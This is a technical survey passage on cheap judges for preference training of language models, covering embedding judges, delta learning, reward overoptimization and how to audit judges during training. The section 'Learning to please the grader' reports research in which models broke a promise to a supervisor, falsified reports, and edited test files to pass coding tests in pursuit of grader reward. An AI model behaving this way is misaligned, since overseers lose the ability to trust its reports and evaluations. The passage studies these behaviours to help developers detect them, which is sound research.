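The better 8B reward model was more accurate than every prompted judge here, at about a hundredth of the price of the best one. Part of its advantage is that its scores aren't whole numbers, so they rarely tie. Lail and Markham also turned reasoning off, so the prompted judges were less accurate than they could have been. The table also doesn't show that a developer can change what a prompted judge rewards by editing the prompt, while a reward model needs new training data.

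Average accuracy can also hide large differences, as it does for the 8B models. On instructions with precise formatting requirements, the Llama version was right 66.2% of the time and the Qwen version 49.1%. A program can check many such requirements using almost no compute.

All these figures describe static accuracy, meaning accuracy on a fixed set of responses. The same judge may be less reliable during training.

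### A small network on stored embeddings

An embedding judge avoids fine-tuning a language model. It works in four steps:

1. Run each prompt and response through a frozen language model and keep one vector, usually the one at the last token.
2. Store the vectors for all the labelled pairs.
3. Train a small network $f$ to give the chosen response's vector a higher score than the rejected one's, with the same loss as for a reward model.
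4. To score a new response, run it through the same frozen model and apply $f$ to the resulting vector.

If $f$ is linear, step 3 is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two vectors. Some embedding services produce separate vectors for the prompt and the response, which the network must then relate. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) describes concatenating the two vectors, their element-by-element product and their absolute difference, which turns 1,536 numbers per text into 6,144 inputs.

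Sun, Shen and colleagues (*Reusing Embeddings*, 2025) compared this kind of judge with fine-tuned reward models. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, 40,000 of each. Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B each wrote ten responses per prompt, and a gold reward model supplied the labels. They trained the embedding-based judges on Gemma 2B embeddings of 2,048 numbers each, using either a three-layer network with fewer than 0.6 million parameters or LightGBM, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The fine-tuned reward models started from GPT-2 or Gemma 2B.

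They varied the number of labelled pairs from 500 to 10,000 and made about 5%, 30%, 40% or 45% of the labels wrong, with more errors where the two responses were close in quality. An error rate of 45% is nearly as bad as flipping a coin. As a rule of thumb, a label that is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ carries about $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ as much information as a correct one. So 10,000 pairs with 45% errors carry roughly as much information as 100 clean pairs, and 10,000 with 5% errors carry about as much as 8,100.

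The embedding judges beat the GPT-2 reward model in every setting. They matched or beat the Gemma 2B reward model when labels were few or very noisy, and they matched it on harmlessness throughout. On helpfulness the Gemma model was better, and its lead grew as labels became more numerous and more accurate. A small network has too few parameters to fit much noise, but it can only use what the frozen embedding already contains. Fine-tuning can change the embedding itself, given enough good labels. Harmlessness may need less fine-tuning because a refusal is a prominent feature of a response.

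Training on 10,000 pairs and testing on 4,000 took 8 seconds for LightGBM and 28 seconds for the small network, both on CPUs. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B took 79 minutes on a V100 GPU, even with a method that updates only a small share of the parameters. The embedding judges also varied less between runs. These results are limited because the labels came from a reward model with artificial errors, not from people, and because Gemma 2B is small by current standards.

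Sun and colleagues describe the embeddings as a free by-product of generation. This is true only if the model that writes the responses also supplies the embeddings. The policy's embeddings change as its weights are updated during training, so a network trained on the old embeddings may be less accurate on the new ones. Taking the embeddings from a frozen copy is safer but requires an extra pass over every response. The judge then takes about as much compute to run as a reward model of the frozen model's size, and it saves compute mainly in training.

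In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a judge of this kind on fresh responses. They split the last token's vector into interpretable features, kept the 256 that best separated good responses from bad ones, and trained a small network on about 1,000 labelled examples. In each of five rounds of DPO, the policy wrote one response meant to be chosen and one meant to be rejected. The base model then processed both responses again to produce the vectors for the judge. Liu and colleagues dropped the pair if the judge scored the rejected response higher.

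### What a single vector can lose

Suppose a 1,500-token proof has one wrong sign in the middle. If the embedding is an average over all tokens, the wrong token contributes 1/1,500 of it, although the vectors of later tokens may also reflect the mistake. If the embedding is the last token's vector, it comes from a model trained to predict what follows. The sign error hardly affects the next word after the proof, so training does little to make the last vector retain information about it.

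An ordinary reward model also bases its score on a single vector, but fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, so it can learn to carry evidence of an error forward to the last token. With a frozen model, the small network can't recover information missing from the vector.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, come close to a direct test. They had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters solve hard mathematics problems, and restarted each failed solution from many points to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. In some solutions, the model could recover up to a certain step but almost never after it. A small network used the model's internal vectors to estimate the probability that the solution was correct. For the 8B model, it rated 81% of the solutions that a single step had ruined as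 at least 50% likely to be correct. It made the same mistake for 47% of the failed solutions that had remained recoverable throughout.

That network had more information than an embedding judge, since it read a vector for every step. Even so, it scored the correct solution above the wrong one in 81% of comparisons, against 77% for a classifier that used only surface features of the text. It also missed failures nearly as often on problems that the model couldn't solve from the start, so single-step errors aren't the only difficulty. The vectors may contain more information than this network extracted, since a second network, trained differently on the same vectors, gave single-step failures lower scores than recoverable ones.

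Other evidence is more favourable. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, averaged Llama 3.1 8B's vectors over each solution to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Using these averages, a linear classifier distinguished correct from incorrect solutions about 80% of the time. Their full method, SWIFT, scores every token and takes a weighted average, so more informative tokens can count more. When SWIFT picked the best of up to 64 solutions, average accuracy on MATH was 57.5%, compared with 52.9% for an older 8B Skywork reward model and 51.1% for another reward model that they had fine-tuned on the same kind of data.

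SWIFT learned from labels of right and wrong answers on the same kinds of problems, not from preferences, and each language model needs its own version. Together, the results suggest that internal vectors contain a lot of information about whether a solution is likely to be right, but much less about whether one particular step has made it wrong. A more direct test would compare an embedding judge with a fine-tuned reward model on pairs of long proofs that differ in a single step.

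### Making new pairs in embedding space

If a judge takes only embedding vectors as input, a developer can create more training pairs without writing any text. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, do this with a method called LENS. They first extract embeddings of 1,000 labelled pairs from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses data and reconstructs it, learns to represent each embedding with 16 numbers. Its training also moves the representations of chosen and rejected responses further apart. LENS then adds random noise to the 16 numbers, turns the results back into full embeddings, and gives each one the label of the response it came from. Finally, it trains a small scoring network on the original and synthetic pairs.

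The new pairs are useful only if the noise doesn't reverse the preference. Tao and colleagues prove that the gap in reward shrinks by at most an amount proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $d$ the number of compressed dimensions, plus a term for reconstruction error. In their tests $\sigma = 0.1$ worked best, so with 16 dimensions $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ is 0.4.

In the test, each judge picked the best of 16 responses, and a gold reward model scored its picks. The units of the average scores have no fixed meaning, so only the differences between scores matter.

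| Judge and source of extra pairs | Helpfulness and harmlessness, original data | With 8 times the data | Reddit summaries, original data | With 8 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned reward model, new text | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Embedding judge, new text | 1.43 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Embedding judge, LENS | 1.43 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |
| Embedding judge, noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

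LENS took 0.4 hours on one A100, compared with 5.2 hours for writing and labelling new text. Its higher accuracy is surprising because a well-trained reward model had labelled the new text, so those pairs contained judgements that neither the original data nor the LENS pairs had. LENS may work because training on many slight variations stops the scoring network from relying on chance patterns in 1,000 examples. That would explain an improvement over the original data but not over the newly labelled pairs, so the result needs independent replication. LENS also can't label a new response by itself, because the scoring network it improves still needs an embedding of each response.

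### The policy as its own judge

Self-rewarding training prompts the policy to judge its own responses, so there is no separate judge model to train or host. This saves memory and engineering work, but the policy still has to process each response again and generate a verdict. Another version uses less compute by skipping the verdict and preferring the response with the higher probability under the policy, or the higher log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. Generation already produces the policy's probabilities, and DPO needs the reference model's anyway, so labeling adds almost no compute.

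The free label seems to be of little use. Tang and colleagues found that their trained policies could barely rank their own samples better than chance. Tao and colleagues used self-judging to label extra data for a reward model and measured the result in the same way as for LENS. With eight times the original dialogue data, the score was 1.93 with labels from a separate reward model, 1.77 with labels from prompting the language model to judge its own responses, and 1.32 with labels that favored the more probable response. The original data alone scored 1.49, so adding the probability-based labels made the result worse. On summaries, the three scores were 1.23, 0.95 and 0.62. Prompting a capable model to judge its own responses may therefore save resources, but raw probability is a poor substitute for a judge.

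### Labelling by model size

The cheapest label requires no judge. In delta learning, a larger model and a smaller one from the same family answer each prompt, and the larger model's response is always the chosen one. Geng and colleagues tested this on Tulu 3 8B SFT, whose developers had spent about $10,000 on GPT-4o judgements for 271,000 prompts, or nearly 4 cents per prompt. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the strong models' responses and the judgements with pairs made by delta learning. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks.

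| Training pairs | Chosen model's own score | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, labelled by GPT-4o | 57.5 | 62.9 |
| Original Tulu 3 pairs, labelled by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

The best size-labelled pairs matched the original data, and GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of their labels. The trained model also performed much better than the models that wrote its training data. A further test on OLMo 2 7B gave a similar result.

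In Pan and colleagues' formula, the best-fitting policy depends on the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions, which helps to explain how mediocre responses can improve a better model. Suppose the chosen responses come from a larger model that makes a certain mistake 20% of the time, and the rejected ones from a smaller model that makes it 40% of the time. The ratio is 0.5 for responses with the mistake and 1.33 for those without. With β at 1, a policy that makes the mistake 10% of the time would move to about 4%, even though the mistake is twice as common in the chosen responses as in the policy's own. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses would instead move the policy toward 20%.

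Geng and colleagues showed the same effect with bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that favored three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a new heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs in which both responses had three headings had almost no effect. Preference training moves a model in the direction of the difference between paired responses, far beyond the examples themselves, which is useful when they differ in quality but dangerous when they differ in style.

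They also prove a version of this for logistic regression, where each model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on how closely it aligns with the true direction. Subtracting the weaker teacher's direction from the stronger one's gives a vector that points partly toward the true direction, however poor both teachers are. With many dimensions, the teachers' errors are usually almost unrelated to the student's, so they rarely cancel the benefit. The useful part of the signal shrinks as the student improves, and training too long lets the student learn the teachers' errors.

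Not every size gap between the two models improves the policy. Across 21 pairings of Qwen 2.5 models, results improved as the quality gap grew to about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B one made the policy worse than before training. In those runs, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that the policy was learning to avoid good answers, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

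Delta learning also labels responses by which model wrote them, a practice that did serious harm in He and colleagues' experiments and in Wang and colleagues' safety training. The results probably differ because those studies mostly paired the policy's own responses with another model's, so training pushed the policy toward or away from its own way of writing. In delta learning, the policy writes neither response, and two models from one family probably differ less in style than unrelated models do.

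### Labelling responses the policy has just written

Some cheap judges work only on data that already exists. A loop that generates new responses needs the following from each:

| Judge | What it needs to label a new pair |
|---|---|
| People | Annotators' time, usually days or weeks |
| Prompted or reasoning model | At least one call per pair or per response, and time to write the verdict |
| Reward model | One pass over each response |
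| PairRM | One pass over each pair |
| Small network on embeddings | A pass over each response through the same frozen model that produced the stored vectors |
| The policy, by prompt | A call to the policy, whose judgement changes as it trains |
| The policy, by log-ratio | Probabilities from the policy and the reference model |
| Model size | A response from a second model that is clearly stronger or weaker than the policy |

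Size-based labels have the most serious gap because they can't rank two new responses from the same policy. The developer can instead pair each new response with one from a weaker model. Geng and colleagues tried this once, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B version, and its average score rose only from 63.9 to 64.3. The developer could also train a reward model on size-labelled pairs and use it to score new responses. But the easiest way to predict the labels may be to recognise which model wrote each response, and that wouldn't help the reward model rank two responses from the same policy.

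## What a cheaper judge loses

Test accuracy measures how often a judge is right about a fixed set of responses that someone else collected. During training, the judge scores responses that the policy generates, and each update moves the policy toward responses the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A mistake too rare to affect test accuracy can therefore determine the outcome of training.

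Suppose the judge overrates one kind of response by a full point, and that kind makes up one in a thousand of the starting model's responses. All other responses get the same score. A test set of 2,000 pairs contains about four overrated responses, so the mistake lowers the judge's measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the judge's score, and rescales. With β at 0.1, the overrated responses grow from 0.1% of the policy's output to 96%.

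### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a method most later studies copy. Because human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained proxy judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, separately using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

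If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant $a$ describes how fast quality rises at the start, and $b$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both constants differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

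For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at a distance of $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where it equals $bd$. To take invented values, if $a$ is 1, reducing $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak score from 1.8 to 3.1 and moves it from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 106. A modest improvement in the judge can therefore allow much more training before quality falls. In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed.

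A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A 6B policy peaked at almost the same distance as the 1.2B one. Rafailov and colleagues later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores, and that its error was half that of a simple quadratic curve.

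More training data for the judge moves the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70B gold judge and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. In this simple form, 500 times as many comparisons raise the attainable gain by only 40%. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, which is 12.6 for 300,000 comparisons, further optimisation brings no more benefit and may do harm.

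The 12.6 figure isn't a reliable limit for DPO, because Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that to get the same gain, reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than picking responses does. The exact formula is also uncertain, because $\log M$ fitted the results for the smallest proxy about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ did.

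### Why test accuracy predicts so little

Test accuracy is most useful when the policy stays fixed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its benchmark, used earlier to compare judges, were a good guide to how well a judge picks the best of several responses. They were a poorer guide to results with PPO, where the policy changes as it learns. High accuracy was necessary for good training but didn't guarantee it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models didn't always train better policies.

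*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two reasoning judges, Qwen3 14B and RRM-32B, that scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. Each judge was used to train a Qwen3 8B policy in the same setup, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3 14B improved, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following.

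Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to judges reaching correct verdicts for bad reasons. In their example, a judge rightly prefers a comforting reply to a cold one, but only because the comforting reply uses bullet points. A policy trained by this judge would learn to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to compare each judge's reasons with a set of reference reasons. On HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match, compared with 40% of Qwen3 14B's.

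Across the judges used for training, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's average score, while the share of verdicts with both the right label and the right reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The true gap is probably smaller, because there were only a few judges and their accuracies on HelpSteer3 all fell between 73% and 76%. Any measure that varies so little will correlate weakly with results. Another limitation is that Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and also decided whether the judges' reasons matched them.

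Training a judge on labels alone can make this problem worse. Label-only training raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with bad reasons rose from 40% to 47%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded only verdicts with good reasons, that share fell to 29%. A policy trained with the resulting judge averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for one trained with the label-only judge.

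### A scaling study in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared many judges inside a training loop. They chose creative writing because no program can check whether a story is good. Their gold judge was a Qwen3 32B model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes was marked as better. They then used it to relabel about 21,800 other pairs and trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those pairs.

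At each size they built two judges. They trained the short-answer judge, which gives only its verdict, by supervised fine-tuning, and the reasoning judge by GRPO, with a reward for each correct verdict. They then used the judges to train Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters through online DPO. For every prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the judge compared them in both orders. They dropped the pair if the two verdicts contradicted each other.

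On the fixed test set, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the short-answer judges at every size, but the short-answer judges usually trained better policies. The table shows how far ahead the policy trained by the short-answer judge was at its best, in Elo points calculated from the gold judge's comparisons. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the short-answer judge's policy | 95% interval |
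|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with the short-answer judge produced the better policy in seven of eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the difference excludes zero. This judge also takes less compute to run. By the end of training, policies trained with reasoning judges had fallen an average of 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for those trained with short-answer judges.

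In one run, a 4B policy over-optimized against its own reasoning judge. Between updates 320 and 460, its rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. By then, a policy trained with the same Qwen3 model as a judge, but without any judge training, had overtaken it with a gold rating of 542.

Judge training can also go on too long. A 4B reasoning judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 updates and 82.3% after 300. The earlier checkpoint produced the better policy, but a developer who kept only the most accurate checkpoint would have discarded it.

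Judges larger than the policy still helped. With a 4B policy, the average of the five best gold ratings was 1,467 with a 4B short-answer judge, 1,513 with an 8B one and 1,630 with a 14B one. For reasoning judges, the 8B model did slightly better than the 14B one. Swamy and colleagues had found no benefit from larger reward models when a small policy summarised Reddit posts, perhaps because summaries are easier to judge than stories.

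These results depend heavily on the gold judge. It is a short-answer Qwen3 model trained in the same way as the short-answer judges, so it may share preferences with them that readers don't have. It agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people wrote those stories, and nobody checked its judgments against human opinions of the stories the policies generated.

Raychev and colleagues tested the ranking with a second judge, Qwen3 235B, which compared the policies' best outputs on 80 prompts. It preferred the short-answer judge's policy in 42 cases (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%). This included 17 of 40 cases with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges. The gold ratings in the table would imply about 27 and 33. The second comparison therefore doesn't show that the short-answer judge's policy is better, and it gives little support for the size of the advantage in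 the gold ratings.

The winning policies had also become repetitive. With a 4B policy and a 4B short-answer judge, 94% of the outputs at the peak began with the same line. Repeated lines were more common in these outputs than in those of the matching policy trained with the reasoning judge.

Each setting had only one training run, and the two kinds of judge differed in both training method and format, so the study doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse. It provides stronger evidence that the ranking on fixed data did not predict the ranking in training, even when the same gold judge supplied both.

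### What the policy can lose

A judge's rare errors do the most visible damage. In the harmlessness runs of Oh and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B reached a win rate of 97.9% with randomly chosen pairs and an old, weak reward model built on DeBERTa. Its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, however, fell by 5.3 points. With the Skywork reward model, the win rate was 60.9% and accuracy rose by 1.2 points. The weakest judge therefore gave the highest win rate. When asked what naphthalene does, one Llama 3.2 3B policy trained with the DeBERTa judge replied with a remark about an election.

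Diversity is harder for any judge to protect. A judge compares two responses to one prompt, so it can't detect that the policy opens a thousand different stories with the same line, and each story may deserve to win its own comparison. A larger or more accurate judge has the same limitation, but a simple count of repeated openings reveals the problem.

Minority preferences can disappear even if the judge is perfect. Suppose 60% of people prefer a brief answer and 40% prefer a detailed one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge that learns this split exactly scores the brief answer 0.41 points higher. If the starting model gives brief and detailed answers equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy gives brief answers 98% of the time.

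Machine labels can hide disagreement by recording only the winning response. In one experiment, Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random, with probabilities based on the gold judge's scores, so pairs with close scores received mixed labels. Overall, 33.6% of the labels favored the lower-scoring response. A judge that always picks the higher-scoring response removes all of this disagreement from the data. The population was simulated, so the figure doesn't show which real groups would lose out.

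Safety training depends on distinctions that a weak judge may miss, such as the difference between a careful refusal and an empty reply. An empty reply can't cause harm, but it doesn't answer harmless questions either. In one run, Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with a safety reward model, and its replies shrank to nothing. After 200 updates, 10 of 16 sampled replies were already empty.

Many judges also share biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how often reward models and people prefer a response edited to add one feature, such as length, jargon or flattery. The difference was more than 50% for jargon and vagueness and about 15% for structure, such as lists. It was also substantial for length and flattery. Prompted language models differed from people most on length and vagueness, so paying for a prompted judge doesn't remove these biases.

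A cheap judge trained on a larger model's labels is likely to learn that model's biases. Correcting one bias may not prevent over-optimization. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, over-optimization remained and may have become worse.

### Learning to please the grader

A policy might also learn a more general strategy than exploiting one error, which is to work out what its grader rewards and provide it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

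The test changes what a model believes its grader and OpenAI's leadership want. The researchers fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and training guides. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learns the reverse. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate. If the two copies then act differently, the model is favoring one party's wishes over the other's.

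Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task (%) | Documents say the grader rewards honesty (%) |
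|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The late checkpoint was honest mainly when it had learned that the grader favored honesty. The gap also widened in a second test, where the model could falsify a report. In 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on neutral choices such as quotation marks grew during training, while how the model balanced users, leadership and the law changed much less.

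Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. After gpt-oss-120b learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files, the grader's influence on one coding-style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to preference training. Online DPO and standard RLHF meet the important condition, because a judge scores the policy's own responses and training reinforces the ones that score well. Predicting what the judge will score highly therefore helps the policy on every prompt. Offline DPO gives this strategy less chance to develop, because no judge scores what the policy writes.

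But the rising trend comes from one reinforcement learning run on one family of models, and the tests were mostly short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to depend on context, so a chat model trained on human preferences might show it mainly in conversation. The fine-tuning may also have changed the models in unintended ways, although that would not easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints. Developers who use online preference training have reason to check for reward-seeking, but they have no estimate of how common it is.

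### Auditing the judge during training

A developer can keep most of the savings from a cheap judge by checking it occasionally against a better one. The procedure below needs a few hundred expensive judgements at each check:

1. Choose an auditor that played no part in training the cheap judge, preferably from another model family. It isn't safe to assume that a bigger model is better, since the best 8B reward model in the earlier comparison beat every prompted judge. Have people label about 200 pairs from the policy, and confirm that the auditor agrees with them more often than the cheap judge does.
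2. Before the full run, train small policies with two or three candidate judges, including an earlier checkpoint of the most accurate one. Let the auditor compare the results.
3. At regular intervals, sample two responses from the current policy to each of 200 held-out prompts. Some prompts should resemble ordinary use more than training, in case the policy behaves differently when it expects a grader. Record how often the cheap judge and the auditor agree.
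4. For another 200 prompts, have the auditor compare the current policy's response with one from the best earlier checkpoint. This measures progress, which agreement alone doesn't.
5. Read the pairs on which the judges disagree. At 80% agreement there are about 40, few enough for one person to sort by length, flattery, formatting and safety.
6. Count empty replies, repeated opening lines and refusals of harmless requests, and run a few general benchmarks.

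The 400 comparisons cost about $17 with the most accurate GPT-5.4 setup from the earlier price comparison. The human labels in the first step cost $200 or more, but the developer needs them only once or twice.

The size of the sample limits what each check can show. If agreement is $p$ on $n$ pairs, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 pairs and 80% agreement, the margin of error is 5.5 points, so the true figure could easily be 75% or 85%. The difference between two such audits has a margin of about 8 points. In the comparison with an earlier checkpoint, a win rate below 43% is unlikely to be due to chance. The 80-pair check by Raychev and colleagues had a margin of about 11 points, and they would have needed about 1,500 pairs to distinguish a true win rate of 52.5% from 50%.

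By the earlier rule of thumb for noisy labels, a fall in agreement from 80% to 70% cuts the information in each label from 36% to 16% of that in a correct one. But agreement can also fall because the policy's responses have become more alike, which makes the pairs harder to judge. One way to check is to have the auditor judge some pairs twice, with the order swapped. If its two judgments disagree more often than before, the pairs are probably harder.

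The following rules come from the arithmetic above and the failures described in this section, and no experiment has tested them as a set.

| Audit result | Action |
|---|---|
| The policy beats its best earlier checkpoint and agreement is steady | Continue |
| The cheap judge's scores rise, the auditor finds no progress, and agreement has fallen by more than 8 points | Pause and retrain the judge on current pairs |
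| The policy wins less than 43% against its best earlier checkpoint | Repeat the check on new prompts; if the result holds, stop and return to that checkpoint |
| Many replies are empty or share an opening, or benchmark accuracy drops sharply | Stop at once, whatever the win rate |
| The disagreements show one consistent bias | Correct the labels or replace the judge before continuing |

Retraining needs more labels than an audit provides. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Updating an existing judge may take fewer comparisons, but 2,000 is a sensible first batch and would cost about $84 with the same GPT-5.4 setup. The new pairs should come from the current policy, because those are the responses the judge now has to compare.

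Gao and colleagues also estimated how much retraining the judge helps. If the developer splits a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new judge for each, the final gold score rises by $b\,d\log k$, so going from one judge to two adds as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that every new judge is as good on its stage as the first was, and it must fail when the stages become very short. It suggests that one or two well-timed replacements bring much of the benefit.

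The auditor can also become less reliable with use. Each time a developer uses it to choose a checkpoint or retrain the judge, the policy moves a little closer to the auditor's preferences, including its errors. The best protection is a set of human comparisons that nobody looks at until the end of the run.

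## What developers report doing

Replacing human labellers with a machine judge saves money and time, but it adds to the compute a training run needs. Human labels use no compute, while a machine judge has to process every response it labels. Limited compute is therefore a poor explanation for the spread of machine judges, though a common one. A developer who lacked only compute would do better to reuse stored labels, generate fewer responses or pick a smaller judge. Published training recipes show which of these choices developers make, and sometimes why.

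### People and GPT-4o as judges in 2024

Meta relied on people to compare responses for Llama 3. It collected comparisons and trained in six rounds, each time with responses from its latest models, and used DPO for the preference step. Meta also tried PPO, and reported that DPO needed less compute for large models and gave better results. Compute influenced Meta's choice of training algorithm, but Meta kept its human judges.

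The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used a machine judge for Tülu 3 in the same year. A varied pool of models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers for about $10,000. Human ratings would have cost at least $271,000. After DPO, Ai2 added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### Recipes from late 2025 and 2026

More recent recipes come from developers with very different resources. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Ai2's next family of models, which includes Think for reasoning and Instruct for quick answers. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that a Japanese group trained from scratch. *Ministral 3* (2026) covers small models from the French company Mistral, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two very large ones from China, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) covers work by the American chipmaker NVIDIA.

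| Model | Who wrote the responses, and when | Judge | Reinforcement learning | Reason given for the data or judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, before training | None: the 32B answer always wins | Afterwards, with programs and a Qwen3 32B judge | Too few open reasoning models for a varied pool |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | The same two models and a wider pool, before training | None for some pairs, GPT-4.1 for others | Afterwards, as for Think | The two kinds of pair improve different skills |
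| LLM-jp-4 | The starting model, before training | gpt-oss-120b | None | Licence terms |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | The current policy, during training | A pairwise reward model | None | Better results than offline training |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The current policy, during training | Programs, or the policy itself with written criteria | Used to train specialist models, which DeepSeek then merges | Less human labelling |
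| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | The current policy, during training | A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters | The judge's scores serve as the reward | High-quality training signals |

### What failed in the older Olmo pipeline

All 200,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think come from delta learning, which pairs answers from a larger and a smaller model and always counts the larger model's answer as better. Ettinger and colleagues chose it because the method behind Tülu 3 needs answers from many different models, and few developers had released reasoning models that show their full reasoning. They don't present it as a saving, although it is about as cheap as labelling gets.

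Delta learning also improved the model using answers that were no longer worth imitating. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a development version of the 7B model on Qwen3 32B's answers, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO with the same answers as the preferred ones and the 0.6B model's answers as the rejected ones raised it to 72.9. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a model that had been through DPO was still ahead of one that had skipped it, averaging 74.1 against 71.9, although each figure comes from a single run. Scott Geng, first author of the original delta learning study, also worked on Olmo 3, so this isn't independent confirmation.

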